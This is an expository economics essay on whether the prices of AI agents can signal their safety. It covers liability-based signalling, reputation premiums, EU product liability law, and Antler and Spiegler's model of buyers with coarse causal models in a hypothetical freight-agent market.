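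When the seller pays $50 of each loss, disclosure costs buyers more than it earns the seller. Without disclosure, a safe seller keeps its price down to $32.06 to show that it is safe. Disclosure lets it raise the price to $39.88, which earns it another $61,000 a month and costs buyers $184,000. This result probably depends on the assumption of a single seller, because competitors would limit how far a company could raise its price after a good test result.

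These calculations take safety as given. In *Product Safety*, the seller first does research that determines how safe its product will be. In the table above, when the seller pays only $5 of each loss, the unsafe agent is more profitable because the seller of a safe agent loses so many sales by charging the high price that proves its safety. A company that had developed a very safe product might then keep researching until it found a cheaper and less safe version. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a safe drug made from a rare plant, which its maker might want to replace with a riskier synthetic.

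When γ is above k, safer products earn more and companies direct their research at safety, though they still stop sooner than they would if buyers could see the results. In that case, a company might even welcome a legal minimum standard. The riskiest product that buyers think it might sell determines how far it must cut its price to prove that its product is safer, so a standard that rules out the worst products lets it cut its price by less.

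### A premium that the seller could lose

A company that depends on future sales might still lose by selling an unsafe product. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when the prospect of future sales is enough to keep a seller honest. In their model, a seller can choose to make good or bad products, and no court enforces its promises. If it cheats one customer, every customer hears about it before the next purchase and stops buying from it.

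Even if every buyer hears about it when a seller cheats, that alone isn't enough to keep the seller honest. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product, the seller earns no profit from staying honest, so it loses nothing by cheating. To have a reason to stay honest, it needs a price premium, an amount above cost that it will keep receiving only as long as it keeps its promises.

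Suppose a task costs $8 with a careful agent and $5 with a careless one, and the seller does the same number of tasks either way. Let m be the premium per task over the $8 cost, and r the interest rate over the time it takes customers to discover cheating. An honest seller receives m in every such period, which is worth m/r today. A seller who cheats receives m + 3 once and then nothing, which is worth (m + 3)/(1 + r). These are equal when m = 3r. If customers discover cheating within a year and the interest rate is 5%, a premium of 15 cents is enough to keep the seller honest.

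The longer customers take to find out that an AI system is unsafe, the larger the premium has to be. If they took ten years, it would have to be about $1.89 per task, and if they never found out, no premium would be enough. A price above cost is therefore some reason to trust an agent not to send payments to thieves, since the owner will notice missing money, but hardly any reason to trust it not to leak files, which the owner may never notice. Klein and Leffler also note that the mechanism fails if everyone knows when the seller will leave the market, because in its last period it has no future sales to protect.

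High profits attract competitors, but they can't win customers by charging less, because customers would take a lower price as a sign of cheating. In Klein and Leffler's account, sellers instead compete by spending on things that would be worthless if the seller lost its customers' trust, such as advertising or an expensive sign. A seller that cheats stands to lose what it spent. The same is true of production equipment if the seller couldn't recover its cost by reselling it. A frontier model may be a good example, because it costs a great deal to train and would lose much of its value if customers left its developer.

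To use this reasoning, a buyer needs to know the seller's costs. A price of $9 per task could mean that a careful seller is earning a premium of $1, or that an inefficient seller spends $9 on each task and has no premium to lose. Klein and Leffler say this is why buyers can't rank sellers' quality perfectly by price. A conspicuous investment is more informative, because it shows that the seller expects to earn the money back.

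### What sets γ for an AI system

For many business customers, the contract largely determines who pays for losses. Some sellers use it to leave losses with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's clients bear the losses its AI agent causes. A large customer may negotiate a warranty or insurance, which would change γ for that customer but not necessarily the list price.

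When a product injures someone, liability law overrides the warranty, as Daughety and Reinganum note. In the United States, a seller is liable for harm that a product defect causes to people or property, according to the legal restatement quoted in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010). The defect can be in the product's manufacture or design, or it can be a failure to warn. But the freight broker's most likely loss is a payment that goes to the wrong account, which isn't an injury and doesn't look much like property damage either. It is also less clear how far rules developed for cars and drugs apply to an agent that customers use over the internet.

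Even where the law puts the loss on the seller, γ will usually be lower than the law alone would make it. Daughety and Reinganum list several reasons: victims don't sue, they can't prove what caused the harm or that the seller was at fault, or the law caps their damages. All of these could apply to an injection attack. The customer may not notice the attack, and a customer who does has to show that the attacker got in through a weakness in the agent rather than through a careless employee or a badly configured mail server.

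The European Union has changed its rules on some of these points through a new Product Liability Directive. The Directive extends to AI and other software and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, explains how the Directive makes it easier for victims to prove their case. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence in an understandable form, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim. The Directive also covers the loss or corruption of data and medically recognized psychological injury.

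Member states had to write the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after December 8. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, that had made no known public progress. Germany's new law takes effect on December 9 and can make manufacturers liable for damage from missing security updates, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026).

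National differences will remain. A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product came out. This defense could be very useful to AI developers, who often find new kinds of failure after release. Germany keeps it for most products, but Finland will still exclude it, so γ could be higher in Finland than in Germany for the same model.

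The Directive helps the broker much less. ActuIA points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand becomes liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Some European lawmakers also want separate liability rules for AI, but *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the parliament's centrist parties were divided over them.

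So the same model can have several values of γ at once. It may be close to zero when an American company's agent misdirects a payment and much higher when a consumer app in Finland injures someone. If the developer charges both customers the same token rate, that rate reflects its average liability across customers. A customer who knows exactly what the seller would owe *them* still can't tell whether a higher price indicates a safer or a less safe product. Products from before and after the start date can also be on sale together under different rules.

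### Doubts about liability and prices

Liability can also improve buyers' decisions even if they infer nothing from the price. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a widget that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average. If the seller isn't liable, the widget sells for $10. A buyer who values the widget at $10.85 and thinks the average harm is only 75 cents buys it and loses 15 cents on average. If the seller must pay for the harm, the price rises to $11 and this buyer doesn't buy it. The buyer's beliefs about the danger no longer matter because the price already includes the average harm, which would help buyers of AI a lot.

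Polinsky and Shavell doubt that liability works so neatly in practice. They cite studies finding that for every dollar victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. The seller's share also raises the price. If each $1 of compensation cost the seller another 50 cents in lawyers' fees, the widget would sell for $11.50, and someone who valued it at $11.20 would go without it even though it costs only $11 to make and use. Legal costs thus make prices overstate the harm, but the gaps in enforcement that Daughety and Reinganum describe have the opposite effect. An outsider can't easily tell which effect is larger for a given product.

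They also find little evidence that liability makes widely sold products safer. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell no faster than before. Lawsuits over the diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, and the vaccine stayed essentially the same. A study of American car deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect of liability either.

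It isn't clear that these findings carry over to AI. Polinsky and Shavell partly attribute them to strong pressures other than liability. Aircraft buyers look closely at safety records, and regulators supervise the makers of aircraft, cars and vaccines, so liability had little to add. Buyers of AI agents have no comparable safety records, so market pressure on safety is weaker and liability might add more.

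Polinsky and Shavell's skepticism is also limited to harm that products do to their buyers. They think the case for liability is stronger when a company harms people who aren't its customers, as in an oil spill, because those victims can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. Most victims of a failed safeguard against misuse would also not be the developer's customers. If developers had to compensate them, prices would reflect some of the damage that φ leaves out, and an unsafe model would cost more to supply even if it never harmed its own users.

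## Buyers who read the same price through different models

A company that sets its own price can use it to signal how safe its product is. In a competitive market with many small sellers, no seller can do this, because each has to charge the going rate. That rate depends on how much sellers can gain at their customers' expense and on how much harm buyers expect. Antler and Spiegler modeled a market like this in a paper last revised in April 2025. All the buyers in their model know that a low price may come with hidden harm, but some can infer the amount better than others. Most earlier economic work on hidden charges, going back to Gabaix and Laibson in 2006, assumed instead that buyers don't know about the charges.

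### Sellers who gain at the buyer's expense

Suppose many companies make agents that book freight, and each can serve one customer. All amounts are per task. Running the agent costs every maker $8, written c. A maker can also earn money at its customer's expense by running up needless usage charges, sending freight to overpriced carriers that pay it a commission, or selling the customer's shipping data to competitors. Every dollar the maker gains in these ways costs the customer a dollar.

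The state θ determines the most that any maker could gain like this, written S(θ). Here the state records whether makers can get away with selling data and whether carriers pay commissions. Each fact is 1 if the practice is possible and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that regulators always block at least one of the practices and that the three remaining states are equally likely.

| State | What makers can do | Most a maker can gain, S |
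|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Run up charges | $10 |
| (0,1) | Run up charges and take commissions | $13 |
| (1,0) | Run up charges and sell data | $13.60 |

Only the makers know the state. They also differ in how much of this potential they exploit. A maker of type π gains the share π of S(θ), and the types are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In state (0,1), for example, a maker of type 0.5 would take $6.50 from its customer. Antler and Spiegler suggest that sellers differ because some are more ingenious, some have more scruples, and some face stricter regulation.

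A maker enters the market if it at least breaks even, which means

p − c + πS(θ) ≥ 0.

At a price of $5 in state (0,1), a maker loses $3 on every task before any hidden gain, so it enters only if its π is at least 3/13, or about 0.23. In general, the threshold is π* = (c − p)/S(θ). At $5, about 77% of makers enter, and they are the ones that treat their customers worst, which is adverse selection, as in the used-car market.

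The harm that active makers do is spread evenly between c − p, which is the least that lets a maker break even, and S(θ). Average harm is therefore

φ(θ) = ½[S(θ) + c − p].

At a price of $5 in state (0,1), average harm is $8, halfway between $3 and $13. Raising the price by $1 would lower average harm by 50 cents, because makers that cause a dollar less harm could then afford to enter, though the worst makers would remain.

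Prompt injection fits this set-up less well. If a criminal uses it to divert a payment, the criminal gets the money, and the maker gains only what it saved by neglecting its defenses. That saving need not equal the customer's loss.

### From the price to the expected harm

A task is worth about v* = $12 to each buyer, so each trade creates Δ = v* − c = $4 of value. The hidden harm only moves money from the buyer to the maker. Buyers differ very slightly in what a task is worth to them, and this difference matters. A buyer doesn't know the state or which type of maker it will get, and it buys if the price plus the harm it expects is no more than the task is worth to it.

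A buyer's subjective model, M, is the set of facts the buyer takes into account. Two facts allow four possible models, and all four kinds of buyer are present here. Rational buyers track both facts. Data watchers track only whether makers can sell data, commission watchers track only commissions, and the remaining buyers track neither. Buyers who leave out at least one fact are called coarse buyers.

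All of them go from the price to the harm in two steps. A buyer first infers the facts in its own model from the price, using accurate records of which facts went with which prices. It then predicts the harm from those facts alone, using accurate records of how much harm followed when they held. Antler and Spiegler write this as

μ_M(φ | p) = Σ μ(θ_M | p) μ(φ | θ_M),

where θ_M stands for the facts in the buyer's model, μ for long-run frequencies, and the sum runs over all the values those facts could take.

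In equilibrium, state (0,0) has a price of $6 and average harm of $6, state (0,1) has a price of $5 and average harm of $8, and state (1,0) has a price of $4.80 and average harm of $8.40. A data watcher who sees a price of $5 knows from the records that makers could never sell data when the price was $5, and correctly infers that shipping data is safe. But data was also safe whenever the price was $6, and harm averaged $7 across those two states. The data watcher therefore expects harm of $7, while the true average at a price of $5 is $8.

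Both steps used correct statistics. The data watcher wrongly assumed that once you know whether data is safe, you can learn nothing more about harm from the price. A price of $5 also shows that carriers are paying commissions. Commissions are a confounder because they affect both the price and the harm. Antler and Spiegler called this mistake "confounder neglect" in the first version of the paper, from September 2024.

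The same calculation gives the harm that every kind of buyer expects in every state.

| Buyer | Expects at $6, state (0,0) | Expects at $5, state (0,1) | Expects at $4.80, state (1,0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | $6.00 | $8.00 | $8.40 | $7.47 |
| Data watcher | $7.00 | $7.00 | $8.40 | $7.47 |
| Commission watcher | $7.20 | $8.00 | $7.20 | $7.47 |
| Tracks neither | $7.47 | $7.47 | $7.47 | $7.47 |

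Rational buyers expect the true average harm in each state. The other buyers are wrong in at least two of the three states, but every buyer's expectations average $7.47, the true long-run average. The averages match because any buyer who follows the two-step rule averages the harm within groups of states, which never changes the overall average. A data watcher, for example, replaces the harm in states (0,0) and (0,1) with the average of the two, which makes one forecast too high and the other too low by the same amount.

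Economists sometimes define rational expectations as forecasts that are right on average. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, Spiegler argues that rational expectations require much more than that, because people must also have a correct picture of how all the relevant variables vary together. He also shows that people with a wrong causal model are sure to get the average right only if, whenever they think two things both cause a third, they also allow for a direct link between those two.

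A buyer can break this condition by knowing more than a data watcher does. Suppose another market has two practices. Both are possible 40% of the time, neither is possible 40% of the time, and each is possible alone 10% of the time. Harm is $10 when both are possible and zero otherwise, so it averages $4. A buyer can infer from the price whether the first practice is possible, and knows that harm requires both, but thinks the two are unrelated. When the first is possible, this buyer gives the second a 50% chance and expects $5 of harm. When the first isn't possible, the buyer expects none, so the average estimate is $2.50. Someone who had never heard of the second practice would expect $8 when the first is possible and nothing otherwise, which averages to the correct $4.

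This matters for AI because failures often share a cause. A maker that is short of money might cut back on both testing and monitoring. A buyer who knows that testing and monitoring each protect against harm, but not that makers tend to cut both together, would underestimate harm year after year. Antler and Spiegler's basic model rules out this kind of error, so its buyers are probably better forecasters than real buyers in this respect.

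### Why don't buyers just look up the harm?

An obvious objection to the two-step rule is that the data watcher, with such good records, could look up how much harm usually followed a price of $5 and find the right answer, $8, without knowing anything about data or commissions. Antler and Spiegler point out that a buyer who sees a direct link between price and harm forms correct beliefs.

Their rule closely resembles the one in *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson 2020), where the same objection arises. In one of that paper's examples, an event happens only if two facts both hold, and each holds half of the time, independently of the other. A woman who thinks that only the first fact matters learns that the second one doesn't hold. The event is now impossible, but she still gives it a probability of 1/4, because she uses information only to infer the facts in her model,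 and the news has no bearing on the first fact. She would also have answered 1/4 if she had learned that the second fact did hold, when the right answer would have been 1/2.

Mailath and Samuelson admit that she seems to be throwing away useful information. They answer that the example simplifies a world with too many variables for anyone to check them all, where people must decide what is relevant before they look at any data. Investors who study a company's cash reserves and debts tend to ignore much of its share price history, while those who study price charts tend to ignore some of its finances. Neither group is likely to check how the share did under different signs of the zodiac, whatever the record might show.

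This answer is less convincing for prices, because a price is a single number that everybody can see. The two-step rule is most plausible when buyers know how much harm each cause produces but not how much occurs at each price, which could easily be true of AI agents. A buyer who learns about harm from news stories and incident reports will hear a lot about what went wrong but little about what the agent cost per task. But a buyer with a good database of prices and losses would have no excuse for the data watcher's mistake.

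### Why the price reveals the state

Antler and Spiegler prove that, despite buyers' confusion, each state has a different price in any interior equilibrium, meaning one in which some sellers always enter the market and some always stay out.

Suppose the price were the same in two states, and buyers knew nothing about the state except the price. Each buyer would then expect the same harm in both states, so the same number would want to buy. This holds even if buyers misinterpret the price.

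Makers do know the state, and S(θ) differs in every state by assumption. The equilibrium is interior, so the price is below c and every maker needs some hidden gain to break even. The threshold (c − p)/S(θ) is therefore lower where S is higher, and more makers enter there. The two states would then have the same demand but different supply. Supply has to equal demand in each state, so the price can't be the same in both.

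The proof fails if the equilibrium isn't interior. Suppose S were only $2 in one state and $3 in the other, with both equally likely. If the price were about $10.75 in both, makers would cover their costs without any hidden gain, so all would enter in either state. Average harm would be $1 in one state and $1.50 in the other. Buyers would expect $1.25 of harm, so they would pay about $10.75 in both states. Even a rational buyer couldn't tell the states apart from the price.

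It also fails if a task is worth exactly $12 to everyone. If all buyers were rational, the price could then be $2.70 in both state (0,1) and state (1,0), even though average harm would be $9.15 in one and $9.45 in the other. Buyers who couldn't tell the states apart would expect $9.30 in harm, for a total cost of exactly $12, and wouldn't care whether they bought. About 59% of makers would enter in the first state and 61% in the second, and the number of indifferent buyers who bought could happen to match supply in each. Small differences in what the task is worth to buyers rule this out, because only those who value it at more than $12 would buy at $2.70, and there would be equally many of them in both states while supply differed.

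Antler and Spiegler acknowledge that their approach could be criticized because the proof needs buyers to differ in how much they value the product, while the rest of the analysis assumes that these differences are negligible. They defend this by comparing it with the theory of repeated games, where economists often assume that players are impatient and then study what happens as the impatience shrinks toward zero. The mathematics is fine, but in practice a rational buyer has to know the rule linking prices to states very precisely, because only 20 cents separate a market with commissions from one in which makers sell data.

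### The state of the market, not the type of the seller

A rational buyer who sees a price of $5 knows that the state is (0,1) and that harm averages $8, but still knows very little about the particular agent it is buying. Every maker charges $5, but the most scrupulous active maker takes another $3 from its customer and the least scrupulous takes another $13. Since a task is worth $12, the 60% of buyers who suffer more than $7 of harm lose money. Records of past prices wouldn't help a buyer avoid the worst makers, because all makers in the market charged the same price in every past period too.

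Makers that would take nothing from their customers stay out of this market. Such a maker would need a price of at least $8 to cover its costs, and the price is below $8 in all three states. The same is true of any interior equilibrium in this model, because every maker would enter at a price of c or more. A buyer would pay a harmless maker up to $12, but can't identify one.

### The equation for hidden harm

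To find the prices, Antler and Spiegler combine what makers do with what buyers do. They assume that the buyers of each kind outnumber the makers. The most optimistic kind could then buy everything on offer, and competition among these buyers drives the price up to the most they are willing to pay. With negligible differences in what a task is worth, this means

p = v* − (the lowest estimate of φ among buyer types).

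Makers' entry decisions gave φ(θ) = ½[S(θ) + c − p]. Substituting the price into this equation, and writing Δ for v* − c, gives

φ(θ) = ½[S(θ) − Δ + the lowest estimate of φ among buyer types].

If all buyers are rational, the lowest estimate is the true φ(θ), and the equation reduces to φ(θ) = S(θ) − Δ. Harm is then $6, $9 and $9.60 in the three states, and prices are $6, $3 and $2.40.

With all four kinds of buyer, it is easiest to guess who is most optimistic in each state, solve the equation, and check the guess. If rational buyers are the most optimistic in state (0,0), then φ(0,0) = ½[10 − 4 + φ(0,0)], so harm is $6 and the price is $12 − $6 = $6.

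In state (0,1), suppose that it is the data watchers, who expect the average of the harm in states (0,0) and (0,1):

φ(0,1) = ½[13 − 4 + ½(6 + φ(0,1))].

Solving this gives harm of $8, so data watchers expect $7 of harm and pay $5. If commission watchers are the most optimistic in state (1,0), the same steps give harm of $8.40, an expectation of $7.20 and a price of $4.80. All three guesses about who is most optimistic are correct, because each of these buyers has the lowest expected harm in the relevant column of the table.

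### Why it is a Bellman equation

This equation has the same form as one that mathematicians use for a different problem. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) covers repeated decisions. In one example, someone owns two gold mines and one delicate machine. Each time the owner uses the machine in a mine, it either extracts a fixed share of the gold left there or extracts nothing and breaks permanently. The risk of breaking depends on the mine. The owner wants to extract as much gold as possible before the machine breaks.

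Comparing every possible sequence of choices quickly becomes impractical. Bellman noticed that the owner needs only a rule for the next choice, given how much gold is left in each mine. Whatever the first choice is, the later ones should be the best possible for the situation it leads to. The value of any situation is therefore the highest available sum of an immediate gain and the value of the situation that follows. An equation that expresses value this way is called a Bellman equation. If later gains matter less than immediate ones, the equation multiplies them by a discount factor smaller than 1.

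Imagine a planner who wants to minimize total cost. In state θ the planner pays ½[S(θ) − Δ] and then chooses one of the buyers' models, which determines the probability of moving to each state next. For example, if the planner chooses the data watchers' model in state (0,1), it is equally likely to stay there or move to (0,0), because data watchers can't tell those two states apart. Each round's cost counts half as much as the previous round's. The lowest total cost the planner can achieve starting from state θ is φ(θ).

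Minimizing harm appears in the equation only because the most optimistic buyers set the price. Nobody in the market has that goal or is solving the planner's problem, and the state doesn't actually move from round to round. The resemblance to a Bellman equation is useful because mathematicians already know a lot about such equations. This one always has exactly one solution. Antler and Spiegler also show that the solution is an interior equilibrium, whatever kinds of buyer are present, if 2Δ is smaller than the lowest value of S but larger than the gap between the highest and lowest values. In the example, 2Δ is $8, the lowest S is $10 and the gap is $3.60.

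Bellman suggested solving such equations by successive approximation, starting with a guess and repeatedly improving it. In this market, the steps can also be read as a sequence of events. Suppose that at first all buyers are rational, so the price in state (0,1) is $3. Then the data watchers arrive. Harm has averaged $6 in state (0,0) and $9 in state (0,1), so they expect $7.50 of harm and bid the price up to $4.50. The higher price brings in makers that take less from their customers, and average harm falls to $8.25. When this shows up in the records, data watchers expect only about $7.13 of harm and raise the price to about $4.88. Each round closes three-quarters of the remaining gap to $5, where the price settles.

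The price in one state also comes to depend on what happens in others. Suppose makers can run up another $1 of charges in state (0,0), so that S rises there from $10 to $11 and stays the same elsewhere. If all buyers were rational, the price in state (0,1) would remain at $3. With the data watchers present, it falls from $5 to about $4.33, because they predict harm in state (0,1) partly from what happens in state (0,0). Someone who had worked out what each price meant would have to work it out again, even though nothing about the makers in state (0,1) had changed.

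The factor of ½ comes from assuming that makers' types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With another distribution, the simple equation no longer holds, but Antler and Spiegler say the equilibrium is still unique as long as, when makers drop out, the average type of the active makers rises by less than the type of the marginal maker. Many common distributions satisfy this condition, so uniqueness doesn't depend much on the even spread.

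### Who buys, and who loses

| | State (0,0) | State (0,1) | State (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $6.00 | $5.00 | $4.80 |
| Average hidden harm | $6.00 | $8.00 | $8.40 |
| Who buys | Rational buyers | Data watchers | Commission watchers |
| Harm they expect | $6.00 | $7.00 | $7.20 |
| Their average loss | $0 | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Price if all buyers were rational | $6.00 | $3.00 | $2.40 |
| Harm if all buyers were rational | $6.00 | $9.00 | $9.60 |

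Data watchers buy only when carriers are paying commissions, and commission watchers buy only when makers are selling data. Each group buys exactly when the danger it doesn't track is present. In state (0,0), where neither danger exists, both groups are too pessimistic, and rational buyers outbid them. Each group's forecasts are right on average over all three states, but it buys only in the state where it is too optimistic.

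This is a version of the winner's curse. A rational buyer stays away at $5 because they would expect to pay $13 in total for something worth $12. A data watcher who sees the agent on sale for $5 could ask why better-informed buyers aren't bidding the price up, but draws no conclusion from their absence.

Buyers who track neither fact never buy, because they expect $7.47 of harm at every price and someone else is always more optimistic. Antler and Spiegler call this the "loser's blessing". These buyers know less than the data watchers but do better, because they lose nothing. Learning to track one danger would make them worse off unless they also learned about the other. A company that has just trained its purchasing staff to ask only about data protection may be worse off in this way.

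Half-cursed buyers, who in Eyster and Rabin's theory partly ignore the price, wouldn't change any of these prices. A buyer affects the price in this market only by being more optimistic than everyone else, which requires a model that picks out the good news. Half-cursed buyers are never the most optimistic, because their estimates always lie between those of a rational buyer and those of someone who tracks neither fact.

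### Could these buyers learn from their losses?

In the model, data watchers buy in state (0,1) for as long as the market lasts and lose an average of $1 on each purchase. If they looked only at their own purchases, they would find an average harm of $8 instead of the $7 they expected.

In state (0,1), the harm to an individual buyer ranges from $3 to $13, depending on the maker, with a standard deviation of about $2.90. Even a buyer who could measure harm exactly would need about 33 purchases, each from a different maker drawn at random, to clearly distinguish an average that was $1 too high from chance. A buyer who runs a thousand tasks with the same maker learns a lot about that maker but gets only one observation of the market. A company that chose a new supplier every year would need about 33 years. Companies that pooled their records could collect enough observations much faster, provided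 that they noticed the harm.

Buyers also can't tell from a persistent loss what caused it. A data watcher who noticed the loss might conclude that shipping data was less safe than the records suggested. Mailath and Samuelson assume that people never give up their models, and cite Einstein's refusal to believe that God plays dice as an example of how firmly people can hold on to one. They don't study how people choose a model in the first place. If AI buyers often revised their models, the errors in the three-state market would probably be smaller, although buyers might still revise them in different directions.

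### Buyers who know both facts but mistake the causes

A buyer who knows all the relevant facts can still go wrong by being mistaken about what causes what. Antler and Spiegler extend their model to such buyers. They draw each buyer's beliefs as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

Suppose the data watchers, the commission watchers, and the buyers who track neither fact leave the market, and two new kinds of buyer join the rational ones. Both new kinds know that regulators always block at least one of the two practices. The first kind thinks data sales determine the price and commissions determine the harm, while the second thinks the reverse.

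In state (1,0), a buyer of the first kind sees a price of $4.80 and correctly infers that makers are selling data and carriers aren't paying commissions. It then predicts the harm from the absence of commissions alone. Harm averaged $6 and $8.40 in the two states without commissions, so the buyer expects $7.20 of harm, pays $4.80 and loses $1.20 on average. It is the most optimistic participant in the market, even though it knows that makers are selling data. A data watcher would not have bought at this price, because it would have recognized that data sales are a sign of greater harm.

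In state (0,1), buyers of the second kind make the reverse mistake. They infer that carriers are paying commissions and that data is therefore safe, so they expect $7 of harm and lose $1. Rational buyers again buy in state (0,0). The prices are still $6, $5 and $4.80, so someone who saw only the prices couldn't tell whether buyers were overlooking a danger or misunderstanding one they knew about.

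## What differing models do to prices, harm and welfare

In the freight-agent market, the most optimistic buyers in each state outbid everyone else and so set the price. The more kinds of buyers there are, the more likely one of them will be too optimistic. Antler and Spiegler worked out how prices, hidden harm and losses change as new kinds of buyers arrive. They found, surprisingly, that confused buyers reduce hidden harm and that well-informed buyers leave the confused ones worse off.

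### Adding one kind of buyer at a time

Take the same three equally likely states, in which a maker can gain at most $10, $13 or $13.60 at its customer's expense, and suppose there are 1,000 makers that can each do one task. At first all buyers are rational. Then the data watchers arrive, who track only whether makers can sell data, and after them the commission watchers. These are the averages over the three states:

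| | Rational buyers only | Data watchers join | Commission watchers also join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline price | $3.80 | $4.47 | $5.27 |
| Hidden harm | $8.20 | $7.87 | $7.47 |
| Price plus harm | $12.00 | $12.33 | $12.73 |
| Tasks sold | 668 | 719 | 778 |
| Makers' total profit | $2,671 | $3,133 | $3,674 |
| Buyers' total loss | $0 | $256 | $562 |

Antler and Spiegler prove that when a new kind of buyer arrives, the values in the first four rows can only move in these directions or stay the same. The proof uses the imaginary planner from their Bellman equation, who minimizes total cost by choosing among the buyers' models. A new kind of buyer gives the planner one more option, which the planner can ignore, so the minimum cost can't go up. That minimum cost equals the hidden harm.

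The economic reason is that optimistic buyers bid up the price, and a higher price brings in makers that take less from their customers. Makers' entry decisions imply that in every state

p = S(θ) + c − 2φ(θ),

so whenever average harm falls by $1, the price has risen by $2. In state (0,1), for instance, the data watchers cut the harm from $9 to $8 and raise the price from $3 to $5. Buyers suffer less harm but pay more in total, and more of what they pay is visible.

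More trade counts as a gain in this model, since every sale creates $4 of value and hidden harm only changes who gets that value. The two kinds of watchers add 110 sales and about $440 of value. But makers' profits rise by about $1,000, of which $562 comes from buyers.

Antler and Spiegler construct an extreme case of this conflict. Suppose there are many warning signs and each group of buyers watches one. When agents are safe, no sign shows trouble and makers can gain at most about $8. In each dangerous state, makers can gain up to about $16, and every sign except one shows trouble. The group watching that one sign concludes that agents are almost certainly safe, expects $4 of harm and pays $8. At that price practically all makers enter, so there is no adverse selection and the market creates as much value as it can. But average harm is $8, which together with the $8 price leaves buyers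 bearing a total of $16 for something worth $12.

### Who bears the loss

Rational buyers neither gain nor lose in this market, because the price is always at least as high as they are willing to pay, but they do affect what happens to others. If all buyers were data watchers, the price would be about $4.50 whenever shipping data was safe. Data watchers would gain 75 cents per task when carriers weren't paying commissions, since harm would then be $6.75, and lose 75 cents when carriers were. The gains and losses would nearly cancel out, though slightly more makers sell in the bad state.

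If rational buyers enter, they recognize the good state and compete until the price reaches $6, which is what the agent is worth there, so the data watchers stop buying in that state. The data watchers still buy in the bad state, where the rational buyers stay away, and they now lose $1 on every purchase. The rational buyers gain nothing, because they pay the agent's full value, and the increase in price goes to the makers.

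Buyers who track neither fact avoid these losses only when other buyers outbid them. If the only other buyers are rational, the buyers who track neither fact expect $7.65 of harm in every state and pay $4.35 in both bad states. They lose about 68 cents per task when carriers pay commissions and 98 cents when makers sell data. They stop losing only when both kinds of watchers are also in the market, because the watchers make the same mistake on a larger scale and outbid them.

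The exact losses also depend on the assumption that a task is worth almost the same to everyone. If tastes differed more, a rational buyer who valued a task at $15 would also buy at $5 in state (0,1) and gain $2. The two-for-one exchange between price and harm comes from assuming that makers' types are spread evenly. But Antler and Spiegler argue that the basic effect needs only adverse selection and buyers whose estimates mix up different states.

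### The same effect in an asset market

Diverse beliefs can raise prices even without hidden harm. Eyster and Piccione (2012), in *An Approach to Asset-Pricing Under Incomplete and Diverse Perceptions*, found this effect in a model where traders choose between a long-lived asset and a one-period bond. The traders can't sell the asset short, so the most optimistic trader sets its price, and the price rises as more theories enter the market.

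In their example, the asset pays $1 every period and the interest rate cycles through 9%, 6%, 3% and 6%. Some traders understand the cycle. Others know that 6% comes between the extremes but think the rate is equally likely to rise or fall from there. If all traders understand the cycle, the asset's price stays between $16.48 and $16.98. If both kinds trade, it ranges from $17.84 to $18.56. When the rate is 6% and about to rise, the traders who don't understand the cycle buy at $18.11, expecting an average price of $18.20 next period. The price then falls to $17.84, so with the dividend they earn about 4% instead of the 6% they could have earned from the bond.

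Like the data watchers, these traders have statistically correct beliefs but buy at the wrong time. Eyster and Piccione also find that traders with middling theories can do worse than those with the crudest theories, who never buy. But traders with an incomplete theory can also earn more than the interest rate by unwittingly buying at the right times, provided that no trader in the market is more sophisticated than all the others.

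But part of the overpricing comes from resale. A trader will pay more than the asset seems worth in the long run because someone more optimistic may buy it later. Nobody resells a completed freight booking, so this part doesn't apply to AI agents. The traders also don't try to infer anything from the current price, whereas Antler and Spiegler's buyers do, often wrongly.

### How much prices move

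If no buyer tracks either fact, a freight agent's price is about $3.80 in every state, even though average harm ranges from $7.10 to $8.90. Small differences in taste make the price vary slightly, so in theory it still reveals the state, but the variation is too small for anyone to use in practice.

Adding rational buyers to this market widens the gap between the highest and lowest prices from almost nothing to $1.65. In a market of only rational buyers, though, adding the coarse kinds narrows the range of prices from $2.40–$6 to $4.80–$6. Antler and Spiegler show that when rational buyers are present, prices always stay within the range they would have if all buyers were rational, and the price in the safest state is the same as in that all-rational market. So coarse buyers mostly raise the low prices that should warn people.

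They also let a change in one state affect prices in others. The extra $1 of charges in state (0,0) that lowers the price in state (0,1) also lowers the price in state (1,0), from $4.80 to about $4.13, because commission watchers base their estimate partly on state (0,0) there too. But if makers could gain another $1 in state (0,1), only the price there would fall, because the buyers who set prices in the other two states don't use state (0,1) in their estimates.

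This asymmetry is fairly general. Antler and Spiegler consider markets with any number of facts, each either good or bad for buyers. Good facts tend to occur together, and for every possible set of facts there is a kind of buyer who tracks it. The buyers who get the product in any state are those who track exactly the facts that are good in that state. A change for the worse in one state therefore raises harm only there and in states where some of those good facts have turned bad. AI prices might fall after a change in what makers could do under safer conditions than today's.

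### Reading the price from outside

Suppose an analyst uses the price of freight agents to estimate how dangerous they are. The analyst knows that a task costs $8 to run, that it is worth $12 to buyers, and that makers' types are evenly spread, but has no records of past prices and assumes that all buyers are rational. In an all-rational market the price is 16 − S, where S is the most that makers can gain, so a price of $5 implies that S is $11 and average harm is $7. The true figures are $13 and $8.

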